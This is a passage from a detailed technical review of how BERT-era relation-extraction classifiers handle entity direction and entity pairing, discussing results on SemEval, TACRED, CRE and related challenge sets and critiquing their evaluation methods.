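The 7.66 also deserves some caution because the base-size networks had relatively little training. Lyu and colleagues trained them for five passes over 8,000 sentences in batches of 100, or 400 updates of the weights. They trained the large networks in batches of 20, or 2,000 updates. Their finding that larger networks recognise direction better therefore doesn't separate the effect of size from that of longer training. Wu and He trained a base-size network nearly equivalent to EM-C in batches of 16, or 2,500 updates, and it scored 87.99. EM-C base did only about as well as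 their version without markers or entity vectors, so perhaps it had hardly begun to use its markers when training stopped. Lack of training is a weaker explanation for the result of EM-C large, which scored 89.00 on set A and still repeated 65.77% of its correct answers.

Another design in the paper, EMR-C, includes the label in the input. The network reads the sentence together with a text such as "Cause Effect e1 e2" and estimates the probability that this relation holds. At test time it does this for every candidate label and picks the most probable one. At base size, EMR-C scored 77.32 on A and 23.59 on B, with a PPR of 22.45. At large size, it scored 84.02 and 46.10, with a PPR of 39.20. It does worse than EM-C on the ordinary test but much better on the exchanged one. Training may explain part of this difference. Each training sentence appeared once with its correct label and once with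 a randomly chosen wrong one. If all wrong labels were equally likely, about one in 18 was the converse of the correct label, so the network was sometimes trained directly to tell the two directions apart. Lyu and colleagues still advise against the design because they consider it roundabout and computationally demanding.

### In the training data, e1 always comes first

A serious objection to reading these scores as a measure of understanding is that e1 always precedes e2 in the sentence, as Yu and Jiang (2016) note when defining the task in *Pairwise Relation Classification with Mirror Instances and a Combined Convolutional Neural Network*. The tagged examples in Hendrickx and colleagues' description of the dataset all follow this order (apples before basket, bottle before canteen, rudders before towboats), and so do the released sentences.

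Every sentence in set B has the second marker before the first, an order that never appears in the SemEval training data. A classifier trained on SemEval can therefore be expected to score lower on set B, and the drop does not necessarily mean that it was not using the markers.

There is a deeper difficulty than unfamiliarity. During training, the markers showed which two nouns the question was about, but which of them was "first" and which "second" was already plain from their positions. Take two rules:

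- The role rule works out which marked noun is the cause and answers (e1,e2) if that noun carries the first marker.
- The order-of-mention rule works out which marked noun is the cause and answers (e1,e2) if that noun comes earlier in the sentence.

The two rules give the same answers on all 8,000 training sentences and all of set A, so training does not favor either one. They disagree on every sentence in set B that has a direction. A classifier that follows the order-of-mention rule, even if it correctly identifies the pressure as the cause of the burst every time, gets a PIR of 100 and a PPR of 0, the same as one that follows the event heuristic.

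The training data contained both directions. *Exploring Causal Directions through Word Occurrences* (Ng and Mollá, 2023) reports 344 training sentences with the label Cause-Effect(e1,e2) and 659 with Cause-Effect(e2,e1). In the test set the counts are 134 and 194, so always naming the later noun as the cause would be right only 59% of the time. A classifier that scores near 90 on set A must therefore use other information about direction, which the wording supplies ("resulted in" versus "caused by"). The identity of the markers adds nothing.

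The order-of-mention rule is still a shortcut as defined earlier, because it works on the benchmark and fails when the numbering of the entities no longer follows their order in the text. It is a mild one in practice because, as Yu and Jiang point out, one can always treat the earlier entity as e1. Anyone who does so and converts the label back afterwards never gives the classifier an input like those in set B, so EM-C large would also score 89.00 on the exchanged set. This doesn't help a classifier that follows the event heuristic when it is asked about two nouns that the sentence doesn't relate.

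Still, the objection doesn't explain the differences between designs. EM-ES, R-BERT and EM-C trained on the same sentences in the same marker order, yet at large size EM-ES and R-BERT got more than half of the pairs right while EM-C got 13% right. The layout of the output layer is a plausible reason. EM-ES has a slot with its own weights for each marker vector, and EM-C does not. If the vector at "burst" in "the burst was caused by pressure" reflects that the burst is the thing caused, training can lead the first slot's weights to associate such vectors with (e2,e1). When the markers change places, the first slot receives the vector at "pressure" instead, which shifts the answer toward (e1,e2).

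This explanation requires that BERT's vectors reflect who does what to whom, and some independent evidence suggests that they do. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) describes an experiment in which the researchers exchanged the nouns themselves, turning "The chef chopped the onion" into "The onion chopped the chef". They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal vectors, to tell subjects from objects. The probe clearly separated "onion" as object from "onion" as subject, although the two sentences contain the same words. The grammatical subject is not always the cause (in a passive sentence it is the effect), and a probe can find information that the network never uses for its answers. But the result makes it unlikely that EM-C fails because BERT can't represent the difference.

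On the evidence so far, exchanging the entities shows which of two rules a classifier design tends to learn when both fit the data equally well. This is useful, but it doesn't measure whether the classifier uses the entities' roles.

### Training on both orders

If a model can fit training data in one entity order from the wording alone, adding the reverse order should prevent this. Lyu and colleagues exchanged the entity markers in the training sentences too, reversed the labels, and added these copies to the originals. A rule that uses only the wording cannot fit the merged set, because each sentence with a directed relation now appears with two opposite labels.

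| Classifier, trained on both orders | A | B | PD | PIR | PPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-C base | 87.85 | 87.58 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 87.72 |
| EM-C large | 89.50 | 89.53 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 90.01 |
| R-BERT large | 89.87 | 89.92 | 0.05 | 0 | 90.59 |
| EM-ES large | 90.48 | 90.21 | 0.27 | 0 | 91.43 |

The gap between the sets nearly disappears. EM-C base rises from 7.66 to 87.58 on set B, and its PIR falls from 79.03 to 0.25. Even the design that seemed worst suited can handle both orders after training on both. PD and PIR are now too close to zero to rank the classifiers, so Lyu and colleagues recommend PPR for classifiers that recognise direction well. PPR can exceed macro-F1, as it does in the last three rows, because macro-F1 also penalises a classifier for finding relations in sentences labelled Other.

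Scores on the ordinary test set rose too, and EM-ES large set a new SemEval record of 90.48. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from learning direction. Merging the sets doubled the number of training examples at unchanged settings, so EM-C base went through 800 updates instead of 400. It gained 6.58 points, reaching 87.85, about the same score as Wu and He got with a similar network, longer training and only one order. The large networks gained 0.50, 0.74 and 1.25 points, but Lyu and colleagues give a single figure for each, with no indication of how much it varies between training runs.

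By then, researchers had been reversing training examples for years to raise the benchmark score. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *Semantic Relation Classification via Convolutional Neural Networks with Simple Negative Sampling*, used reversed grammatical paths as examples of no relation. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Relation Classification by Deep Recurrent Neural Networks with Data Augmentation*, gave the reversed paths the converse label instead. This raised F1 on SemEval from 84.16 to 86.10 when they left out the Other sentences, but reversing those as well lowered it to 83.43. They blamed noise in Other, which is a mixed class of near misses. Lyu and colleagues included Other in their merged set and their scores still rose, so the harm may have been specific to the earlier network.

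Yu and Jiang came closest to the later method. Their "mirror instances" keep the words and exchange only the numbers that give each word's distance from e1 and e2. "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure" therefore appears once with "burst" as e1 and once with "pressure" as e1, under opposite labels. They used separate networks for originals and mirrors and combined the two predictions with learned weights, which gave an F1 of 85.0 when half of the sentences labelled Other had mirrors. Each network handled only one order, so the method improved the score without requiring any single classifier to pass the direction test.

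### A classifier can pass by flipping its old answer

Training on paired samples rules out the event heuristic in its plain form. It doesn't rule out a slightly longer version. Let g(s) be the label that a classifier reads off the sentence s on the assumption that e1 comes first, whichever nouns carry the markers. The flip rule is then:

- answer g(s) if the first marker comes before the second;
- answer conv(g(s)) if it comes after.

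As before, conv turns a label into its converse, so exchanging the markers always changes the flip rule's answer to its converse. The rule's PIR on directed relations is 0, and its PPR equals the accuracy of g on the ordinary test set. Yet the only information it uses from the markers is which one comes first.

If g also takes account of which two nouns are marked and correctly identifies how they are related, flipping its answer yields the role rule exactly, so flipping is not a fault in itself. But a flip rule can also score well on SemEval from the sentence alone. One built on Wu and He's version of BERT without markers would score about 81 on both sets. EM-C base scored 88 on both after paired training. The difference of about seven points suggests that EM-C base also uses the position of the marked nouns, but the first 81 points are no evidence of that.

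The attention pictures for the train-crash sentence can't show whether the network has learned direction or only follows the flip rule. After paired training, EM-C base attends to an entity marker as well as to "caused", which Lyu and colleagues take to mean that the network now captures both the relation and its direction. But a network that follows the flip rule would also need to attend to the verb and a marker. The pictures cover only one sentence and one chosen layer per network (the ninth for these two networks, the fifth for EMR-C), and the caption wrongly gives the label as Cause-Effect(e1,e2), although e1 is the crash and e2 is the attack that caused it.

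Better evidence would come from a sentence that states the same relation twice, with cause and effect in opposite orders. Take the invented sentence "The storm caused the flood, and the outage was caused by the fire", and suppose that g returns Cause-Effect(e1,e2) for it:

| e1 | e2 | Correct answer | Flip rule on the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| storm | flood | Cause-Effect(e1,e2) | Cause-Effect(e1,e2) |
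| flood | storm | Cause-Effect(e2,e1) | Cause-Effect(e2,e1) |
| outage | fire | Cause-Effect(e2,e1) | Cause-Effect(e1,e2) |
| fire | outage | Cause-Effect(e1,e2) | Cause-Effect(e2,e1) |

The flip rule gets two of the four right, and choosing the other direction for g would only change which two. Its PIR is still 0, so the only problem the direction test alone would show is a lower PPR. The four nouns also form eight other ordered pairs, such as storm and fire, which the sentence doesn't relate. The correct answer for those is Other, but the flip rule always gives Cause-Effect. It therefore gets two of the twelve questions right, while the role rule gets all twelve.

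Another option is to rewrite the sentence, for example from "The burst was caused by pressure" to "Pressure caused the burst", with "burst" still marked as e1. This reverses the order of the markers but leaves the correct answer the same. *TextFlint* (2021), a toolkit for testing language software, includes changes of this kind for sentences about employment and birth, listed in its documentation as ["entity position swap with paraphrase"]. Human raters scored the rewritten employment sentences about the same as the originals, 3.43 against 3.39 on one scale and 3.86 against 3.88 on another, so poor English is unlikely to explain a drop in a model's score. A paraphrase catches a flip rule whose g relies on the word "caused" and misses the change from passive to active. A flip rule whose g handles the grammar correctly still passes, so marking other pairs in the sentence is a more searching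 check.

Holding out one relation would test whether a network has learned what the markers mean in general. One could train it on both marker orders for eight of the nine SemEval relations, but on only the usual order for Cause-Effect, and then exchange the markers in Cause-Effect sentences. The network should reverse its answer if it has learned the general meaning, but not if it has learned eight separate pairs of labels, because nothing in the output layer connects Cause-Effect(e1,e2) with Cause-Effect(e2,e1). Lyu and colleagues reversed all nine relations at once, so their results don't distinguish these two possibilities.

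### Later versions of the test

Studies that came after the BERT classifiers also query models in both orders. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) does this with dictionary definitions. A model predicts the relation between two definitions in one order and then in the other, and its prediction is accepted only if the two answers are converses of each other. Any other combination goes into a class named "unmatched", which counts as a wrong answer. This is close to PPR but also covers symmetric relations, for which the answer should stay the same. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) also exchanges the order of two words, but it feeds their internal vectors to a probe and computes a directionality score between 0 and 1 for each relation.

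*An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models* (2023) and *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (2026) also test prompted language models, but they count different answers as correct. In the 2023 experiment, a model asked about (San Francisco, Steven Paul Jobs) instead of (Steven Paul Jobs, San Francisco) should answer that there is no relation, because the list of relations includes "born in" but no label for its converse. The 2026 benchmark keeps only relations that have a named converse in Wikidata, so each order has its own correct answer. A model that answers "no relation" whenever the order looks odd would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

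Another approach is to label direction separately from relation type. *Enhancing Biomedical Relation Extraction with Directionality* (2025) adds direction labels to a corpus of biomedical abstracts. For each pair of entities, one label gives the type of relation, such as a positive correlation, and another records whether the first entity acts on the second, the second acts on the first, or the abstract leaves the direction unclear. Researchers can then measure a classifier's direction errors separately from its relation type errors, whereas a single SemEval label combines type and direction.

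## Sentences that state the relation between other entities

In the direction test, the sentence always relates the two marked nouns to each other, so a flip rule based on the sentence alone can pass. Such a rule fails when the sentence states the relation between entities other than the marked ones. Rosenman and colleagues built the 2020 challenge set Challenging RE (CRE) to test for this failure.

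The sentence about Edward, born in 1561 to John and Mary, comes from this set. In the example as printed by Rosenman and colleagues, the classifier outputs "date of birth" for all three people, although the sentence gives only Edward's birth year.

### From ten million sentences to 3,000

Sentences of this kind are hard to find by hand, so Rosenman and colleagues used a classifier's own answers to locate them:

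1. They took SpanBERT, a variant of BERT whose pre-training works on whole stretches of words, trained it on TACRED and ran it over more than ten million sentences from English Wikipedia.
2. They kept a sentence if it had at least two pairs of entities with fitting types and SpanBERT gave both pairs the same relation. Usually the two pairs share an entity, as (Edward, 1561) and (John, 1561) do.
3. For each of 30 TACRED relations, they drew 100 of these sentences at random.
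4. Two of them then went through the pairs in each sentence and decided, following the TACRED guidelines, whether the relation holds. They used yes-or-no decisions because these are faster and more accurate than choosing from a list of relations.

The second step assumes that when a classifier assigns two people the same date of birth, at least one answer is probably wrong and, if the classifier is strong, the other is probably right.

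The result is 3,000 sentences with 10,844 pairs, of which 4,819 are true and 6,025 false. Eight of the relations connect entities of the same type, such as two people, and each has 600 pairs, or six per sentence. Three entities form six ordered pairs, so the annotators evidently judged each pair in both orders. For "children", "parents" and "parent organisation", the reverse of every true pair is false. At least 424 of the false pairs therefore test the direction of the relation, as the questions of Lyu and colleagues do.

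Only 57% of the sentences contain both a true and a false pair, and only these can distinguish a classifier that links entities to the relation from one that follows the event+type heuristic. The other sentences contain only true pairs or only false ones. One sentence mentions a university with "400 beds" in a student residence, and a classifier would be wrong to label 400 as the university's number of members. The 100 sentences for the relation between an organization and its number of members or employees contain just 41 true pairs, so at least 59 of them have none. To get those right, a classifier only has to detect that the sentence gives no such number.

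### True pairs, false pairs and what guessing would score

In CRE, the classifier accepts or rejects an entity pair for one relation at a time. Acc+ is the share of true pairs it accepts, and Acc− is the share of false pairs it rejects. Rosenman and colleagues chose these measures over precision and recall because neither counts correct rejections, which matter most here.

If every sentence in CRE mentioned its relation, a pure event+type classifier would accept every pair. Its Acc+ would be 100%, its Acc− 0%, and its overall accuracy 44.4%, the share of true pairs in the set. A classifier that always answered "no" would score 55.6%. Another baseline ignores the sentence and gives each relation its most common answer in CRE, such as "no" for "children" and "yes" for "religion". It would score 62.6% by the published counts.

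The last column of the table shows separation, which is the share of true pairs accepted minus the share of false pairs accepted. Separation is 0 for any classifier that answers at random, however often it answers "yes".

| Classifier, trained on TACRED | F1 on TACRED | Acc+ | Acc− | Overall | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | – | 100 | 0 | 44.4 | 0 |
| Always "no" | – | 0 | 100 | 55.6 | 0 |
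| Most common answer per relation | – | 60.3 | 64.3 | 62.6 | 24.6 |
| SpanBERT | 70.8 | 89.7 | 42.5 | 63.5 | 32.2 |
| BERT | 67.5 | 70.0 | 64.8 | 67.1 | 34.8 |
| KnowBERT | 71.5 | 84.2 | 62.9 | 72.4 | 47.1 |
| RoBERTa | 71.3 | 82.9 | 65.3 | 73.1 | 48.2 |

(KnowBERT is a version of BERT with added knowledge from Wikipedia and the dictionary WordNet.)

All four classifiers do better on true pairs than on false ones, as one would expect if they partly rely on the heuristic, but none follows it in every case. BERT, KnowBERT and RoBERTa reject almost two-thirds of the false pairs, whereas a rule based only on the sentence and the entity types could reject a false pair only if the sentence didn't state the relation at all.

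Accepting the remaining third still produces many errors. The sentence about Edward has one true pair for "date of birth" and two false ones. At RoBERTa's rates, a model would extract an average of 0.83 correct birth dates and 0.69 incorrect ones from each sentence like it, for a precision of about 54%.

Acc− may also overstate how well the classifiers perform. They choose among all the TACRED labels but are scored on CRE only by whether they choose the relation in question. A classifier that gave 1561 as the year of John's death would therefore get credit for rejecting it as his date of birth.

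Rosenman and colleagues' second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. They tested the classifiers with the true pairs added to the TACRED test set, then with the false pairs added instead. SpanBERT's precision was 88.2% in the first case and 43.3% in the second, and the gaps for the other three were similar. But a positive prediction is always correct on an added true pair and always wrong on an added false pair, so precision will differ for any classifier that makes mistakes. The gap is 34 to 39 points even for the question-answering networks discussed below, which do better on false pairs.

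### A set selected against SpanBERT

The double answers came from SpanBERT, so it necessarily accepts at least two pairs in every sentence. This lowers its Acc− and raises its Acc+, so its respective scores of 42.5 and 89.7 can't be used to estimate how it would treat a typical sentence about several people.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this kind of effect with 18 networks on four other language tasks. They used one network to filter the easy examples out of a test set, then tested all the networks on what remained. Every network tended to score lower, and stronger filtering networks led to larger drops. But the filtering network's own score dropped disproportionately, and the ranking of the others changed with the choice of filter. CRE's selection is milder because it targets double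 answers rather than errors as such. Still, the scores of BERT, KnowBERT and RoBERTa are probably somewhat lower than they would be on unselected sentences.

The selection of CRE's sentences may explain why two 2020 papers conflict over SpanBERT. Alt and colleagues gave more weight to the TACRED test examples that more of their 49 classifiers got wrong. SpanBERT then came first with an F1 of 61.9, ahead of KnowBERT with 58.7, and they suggested that it generalises better to difficult sentences. On CRE, SpanBERT comes last, with an Acc− about 20 points below the others'. Because SpanBERT had a part in the selection, this gap is poor evidence that it links entities less well. The better evidence for the shortcut is that three classifiers with no part in the selection still accepted 35 to 37% of the false pairs.

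### How often it happens in ordinary text

CRE can't be used to estimate how common such sentences are, because it contains only such sentences. Rosenman and colleagues used a less selected sample when they ran a RoBERTa-based classifier on 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that name both a person and a religion. The classifier labelled 8,156 (38%) as stating the person's religion. They checked 100 of these at random, and 42 were wrong.

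A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the full run probably contains between 2,600 and 4,200 false statements about people's religion. In an example of such an error from *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* (2022), a woman named Bibi refuses her fellow farmhands' demand that she convert to Islam, and the classifier records Islam as her religion.

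This case favours the shortcut more than most, because "religion" is the only TACRED relation between a person and a religion. But the classifier didn't rely on entity types alone, or it would have labelled all 21,284 sentences.

On the ordinary TACRED test set, the error is much rarer. Alt and colleagues examined 1,017 test examples for which the most common answer of their 49 classifiers was wrong, and sorted them by cause. In 109 of them, the predicted relation held between one of the marked entities and a third entity. One sentence says that Bruno's wife, Dayana Rodrigues, was found with Samudio's baby, and the classifiers predicted that Rodrigues and Samudio were married. In another 25, the predicted relation held in the opposite direction. Together, these make up 13% of the errors examined and less than 1% of the test set. The most common error, with 646 cases, was to answer "no relation"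 when the sentence did state one.

Of the 371 cases in which the classifiers wrongly named a relation, and so would add a false triple to a database, 36% involved the wrong pair of entities or the wrong direction. Yet Alt and colleagues also found that error rates were not clearly higher for sentences with an extra entity of the same type as one of the marked ones.

These findings are compatible with the CRE results. An extra person in the sentence does no harm unless the sentence also states the relation in question between other entities, and TACRED includes few such pairs because its annotators labelled only some of the pairs in each sentence. A system that extracts facts from new text has to consider every pair, so it will encounter these cases more often than they occur in TACRED, though how much more often is unknown.

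### Asking a question instead of choosing a label

Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) turned relation extraction into question answering in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*. To find out when John was born, one gives a network a sentence and the question "When was John born?". The network either selects part of the sentence as its answer or indicates that the sentence doesn't contain one.

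Rosenman and colleagues applied a two-question version of this method to CRE. For John and 1561, the questions are "When was John born?" and "Who was born in 1561?", and the method accepts the pair if the network answers "1561" to the first or "John" to the second. This should plausibly help because the network gives only one answer to each question, so answering "Edward" to the second rules out John as the answer to that question.

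Rosenman and colleagues used networks trained on SQuAD 2.0, a general collection of reading questions, some of which have no answer in the text. These networks had seen no TACRED examples, and their F1 scores on TACRED were 52 to 61, much lower than the classifiers' scores. The researchers conclude that the networks do better than the classifiers on CRE.

That holds for SpanBERT, whose overall accuracy rises from 63.5 to 75.5, but the comparison is uneven because the SpanBERT classifier is the one that CRE selects against. For BERT, overall accuracy rises only from 67.1 to 67.4. Its question-answering version accepts about 370 fewer false pairs but misses about 340 more true ones, and its separation is slightly lower, so on these figures it accepts fewer pairs overall but is no better at linking.

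The questions may have held these scores down. For the relation "parents", where e2 is a parent of e1, the published list has "Who are the parents of e1?" and "Who are the parents of e2?". The second question should ask for e2's children. If a sentence says that John is Edward's parent, the pair with John as e1 and Edward as e2 is false, but the method would accept it if the network correctly answered "John" to the second question. "Children" and "parent organisation" have the same flaw. If Rosenman and colleagues ran the questions as printed, a network that answered every question correctly would lose about 7 points of Acc− on reversed pairs alone. The list contains other obvious errors, though, so the questions they used may have been different.

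Cohen, Rosenman and Goldberg (2020), in *Supervised Relation Classification as Two-way Span-Prediction*, ran a closer comparison by correcting these questions and training the networks on TACRED itself, rewritten as questions. For each training example, they wrote two questions for every relation that fits the entities' types. The answer to each question for the correct relation is the other entity, and the remaining questions have no answer. They tried three wordings: a natural question, the bare name of the relation, and a meaningless token reserved for each relation.

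| Network | What it learned from | Acc+ | Acc− | Overall | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | TACRED, as labels | 70.0 | 64.8 | 67.1 | 34.8 |
| BERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 62.9 | 70.9 | 67.4 | 33.8 |
| BERT | TACRED, meaningless tokens | 55.0 | 75.5 | 66.4 | 30.5 |
| BERT | TACRED, relation names | 66.6 | 72.1 | 69.6 | 38.7 |
| BERT | TACRED, natural questions | 72.5 | 75.0 | 73.9 | 47.5 |
| SpanBERT | TACRED, as labels | 89.7 | 42.5 | 63.5 | 32.2 |
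| SpanBERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 75.5 | 50.2 |
| ALBERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 71.5 | 78.3 | 75.3 | 49.8 |
| ALBERT | TACRED, meaningless tokens | 80.9 | 73.2 | 76.6 | 54.1 |
| ALBERT | TACRED, relation names | 78.2 | 79.8 | 79.1 | 58.0 |
| ALBERT | TACRED, natural questions | 81.2 | 79.5 | 80.3 | 60.7 |

(ALBERT is a later and stronger relative of BERT. Its Acc− with SQuAD 2.0 appears as both 78.8 and 78.3 in the source, and only 78.3 fits the overall figure.)

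BERT improves on both true and false pairs when it is given natural questions, so added caution can't explain the gain. Cohen and colleagues attribute it mainly to the training objective, since a network trained to find the missing entity can't succeed just by detecting that the sentence mentions a birth. But the version with meaningless tokens instead of natural questions has the same objective and does no better than the ordinary classifier. The wording of the question therefore seems to matter at least as much for BERT as having to find the entity.

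The size of the network may matter too. Cohen and colleagues trained the large version of BERT but compared it with the classifier from the earlier paper, which used the base version according to that paper's appendix. Part of the rise from 67.1 to 73.9 may therefore come from the larger network. ALBERT has the best scores in the table, but no ordinary ALBERT classifier was tested on CRE, so the effect of the questions on its scores can't be separated from that of the network.

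The method also requires more computation, because it processes a sentence and entity pair twice for every relation that fits the entity types, while an ordinary classifier processes them once. Its precision and recall also depend on how the two answers are combined. When Cohen and colleagues required both answers to be right instead of either one, BERT's precision on TACRED rose from 71.1% to 83.2%, but its recall fell from 72.6% to 50.0%.

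A related approach is to check whether the sentence implies a short statement such as "John was born in 1561". *Label Verbalization and Entailment for Effective Zero- and Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (2021) describes such a system, which needs few or no labelled examples. On TACRED pairs that have a relation, it matched the best system trained on all the data. Most of the overall difference between the two systems came from recognising pairs with no relation.

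### Retraining on half of the set

If the fault lies in what TACRED contains, adding the missing kind of example should repair it. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) introduced a diagnostic based on this idea, which fine-tunes a trained network on a small part of a challenge set, then tests it on the rest and on the original test set. If the network now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails the challenge set, the weakness is in the network. If its score on the original test set drops, the two datasets conflict.

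Rosenman and colleagues retrained all four classifiers on TACRED plus about half of CRE (5,504 pairs) and tested them on the other half.

| Classifier | Acc+ | Acc− | Overall | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | 89.5 → 85.7 | 41.6 → 83.4 | 62.8 → 84.4 | 31.1 → 69.1 |
| BERT | 68.4 → 86.1 | 63.7 → 72.7 | 65.8 → 78.7 | 32.1 → 58.8 |
| KnowBERT | 83.0 → 81.9 | 62.5 → 82.7 | 71.6 → 82.4 | 45.5 → 64.6 |
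| RoBERTa | 85.4 → 83.4 | 68.0 → 82.6 | 75.5 → 83.0 | 53.4 → 66.0 |

Their F1 scores on TACRED stayed about the same or rose slightly, except for BERT's, which rose from 67.5 to 69.9. This is closest to the first of the three outcomes and suggests that the training data is the main cause, although 16 to 21% of the answers on CRE are still wrong.

The classifiers may now link entities to relations, or they may only have become stricter about accepting any pair. Greater strictness can't explain BERT's result, because a stricter classifier accepts fewer pairs of both kinds, and BERT accepted more true pairs than before. It is harder to rule out for the other three, which all accepted slightly fewer true pairs. SpanBERT may have ranked true pairs above false ones all along but accepted too many of both. The published figures aren't enough to settle this, because they cover only one acceptance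 threshold for each classifier. But a large increase in strictness should also have made the classifiers miss more relations on TACRED, and their scores there held up.

Better separation does not necessarily mean that a network is linking the relation to its entities, either. Both halves of CRE come from the same encyclopedia and the same selection procedure, so they share patterns of wording that a network could learn. For instance, biographical sentences often begin with the person whose birth they report. A classifier that assigned the date of birth to the first person named would get Edward's sentence right without working out who was born. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) raises the same concern about question answering, where a network retrained on challenge examples may overfit to peculiarities of the challenge set. A network could also learn the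 balance of "yes" and "no" for each relation, but that would score only 62.6%, so it can account for only part of the new scores.

One could check by retraining on 15 of the 30 relations and testing on the other 15, or by testing on sentences that someone else collected with a different classifier. If the gains also appeared there, they would be much better evidence of linking.

### Scores on CRE since 2020

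Strobl, Trabelsi and Zaïane (2022), in *FREDA*, come close to the second of these checks, because their training sentences are independent of CRE. They annotated 10,022 Wikipedia sentences for 19 relations. At least two people judged each sentence, and every other pair of entities in it served as a negative example. A sentence naming Princess Alberta as the daughter of Queen Victoria and Prince Albert gives two true pairs for "child of" and four false ones, including both true pairs in reverse. The full dataset has 11,160 true pairs and 232,678 false ones. They trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each relation, using the EM-ES design with the large BERT.

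Seven of their relations match relations in CRE. On these, their classifiers reached a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.76 (F1 0.79), while KnowBERT trained on TACRED had 0.63 and 0.87 (F1 0.73). The averages suggest a mixture of linking and caution, and the individual relations differ a good deal:

| Relation | Precision, KnowBERT | Precision, FREDA | Recall, KnowBERT | Recall, FREDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
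| Date of birth | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Spouse | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sibling | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Founder of an organisation | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

CRE has 150 true and 158 false pairs for "date of birth". Given the precision and recall, KnowBERT accepted about 46% of the false pairs, while the FREDA classifier accepted only about 4% and found 93% of the true ones. The FREDA classifier was therefore better at telling the right person from the others in cases like Edward's. For founders, precision rose by only 4 points and recall fell by 23, so the classifier seems mainly to have accepted fewer pairs, rather than become much better at separating true from false ones.

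The extra negative pairs may not account for the whole gain, because Strobl and colleagues changed other things too. Their labels were cleaner than TACRED's, each relation had its own classifier, and their training sentences came from Wikipedia, as CRE's sentences do, whereas TACRED is mostly news and web text. The amount of training data also matters. In a test of annotation speed, they trained "spouse" classifiers on 100 sentences each, and the F1 scores on CRE ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, compared with 0.52 for accepting every pair.

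These appear to be the latest published scores on CRE. There seem to be none from 2025 or 2026, and none for a large language model. The scores therefore describe networks of BERT's generation and can't be applied to current models. The paper by Rosenman and colleagues has only 21 citations in Scopus, according to their university's records.

*Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent evidence that the error persists, but doesn't report how often it occurs. Arzt and colleagues trained LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, on three relation datasets and examined samples of its mistakes. In some mistakes on each dataset, the sentence stated the predicted relation, but not between the marked entities. One sentence reports that a resident of Bridgehampton died in San Francisco. With the two places marked, the model predicted "place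 of death", which should link a person to a place. The event+type heuristic would have rejected this pair because the entity types don't fit. Arzt and colleagues call for benchmarks with harder negative examples, in which words such as "born" and "died" occur without linking the marked pair.

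## Entity names and types as rival cues

The classifiers in the last two tests made errors because they relied on the wording of the sentence and neglected the entity pair. Other experiments from the same years seem to show the opposite, because a network can get much of its score from the two entity names alone.

Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, trained networks on five versions of TACRED and measured their micro-F1. The first version has the full sentence with both entities marked. The second replaces the entities' names with their types, and the third replaces them with blanks that show only which entity is the subject and which is the object. The last two drop the rest of the sentence, leaving only the names in one and only the types in the other.

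| Input | Convolutional network | BERT | BERT with extra pre-training on relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with names | 54.7 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Sentence with types instead of names | 59.1 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| Sentence with blanks instead of names | 44.1 | 57.0 | 58.1 |
| Names only | 43.4 | 46.6 | 43.3 |
| Types only | 29.5 | 27.7 | 30.4 |

BERT scores 46.6 when given only the entity names, about two-thirds of its score with the whole sentence. Each row of the table describes a separate network trained on that kind of input, so the 46.6 measures how well the names in TACRED predict the labels. It doesn't show that a network given the whole sentence uses the names.

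Peng and colleagues looked at examples that BERT classified correctly with the entity names and incorrectly when blanks replaced them. In 31% of the sampled cases, the blanked sentence was too vague even for a person. (One sentence mentions "the leader of the Baptist group, Laura Silsby", and without the word "Baptist" nothing indicates a religion.) In 27%, the blanked sentence was ambiguous, for instance between a country and a state. In the other 42%, the sentence still stated the relation clearly, but the network misclassified it. Peng and colleagues infer that the ordinary classifier may rely on the names to get such sentences right. That is plausible, though the network with blanks was trained differently and may be worse at using the wording.

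### The best cue differs between datasets

In *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2020) compared how well models did on four datasets when given only the sentence with its entity names blanked out, or only the names. Scores were higher with the sentence on TACRED (55.4 against 41.2) and on NYT-10, a set of New York Times sentences (21.6 against 18.5, by area under the curve), but higher with the names on Wiki-Distant (17.3 against 14.5) and on Wiki80, a Wikipedia dataset with 80 relations (76.3% accuracy against 73.4%).

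The Wiki80 result depends on the classifier. With a stronger BERT classifier, Peng and colleagues got 81.0% from blanked sentences and 78.1% from names. An obvious explanation for the Wiki-Distant result is that the dataset's labels come from the names. If Wikidata lists a relation between two entities, every sentence that mentions both receives that label, so "Bill Gates retired from Microsoft" would count as a statement that Gates founded the company. But NYT-10 has the same kind of labels, and there the sentence was a better cue than the names.

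Dai, Karimi and Wan (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Entity Type in Relation Classification*, give the best evidence that the useful cue depends on the data. They trained RoBERTa on six datasets, with these micro-F1 scores:

| Dataset | Text without markers | Names only | Types only | Text with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDI 2013 (drug interactions) | 41.5 | 13.8 | 4.2 | 84.2 |
| i2b2 2010 (clinical notes) | 48.1 | 63.9 | 48.1 | 80.4 |
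| SciERC (computer science papers) | 60.9 | 67.9 | 61.5 | 88.8 |
| TACRED | 24.1 | 47.2 | 33.1 | 70.2 |
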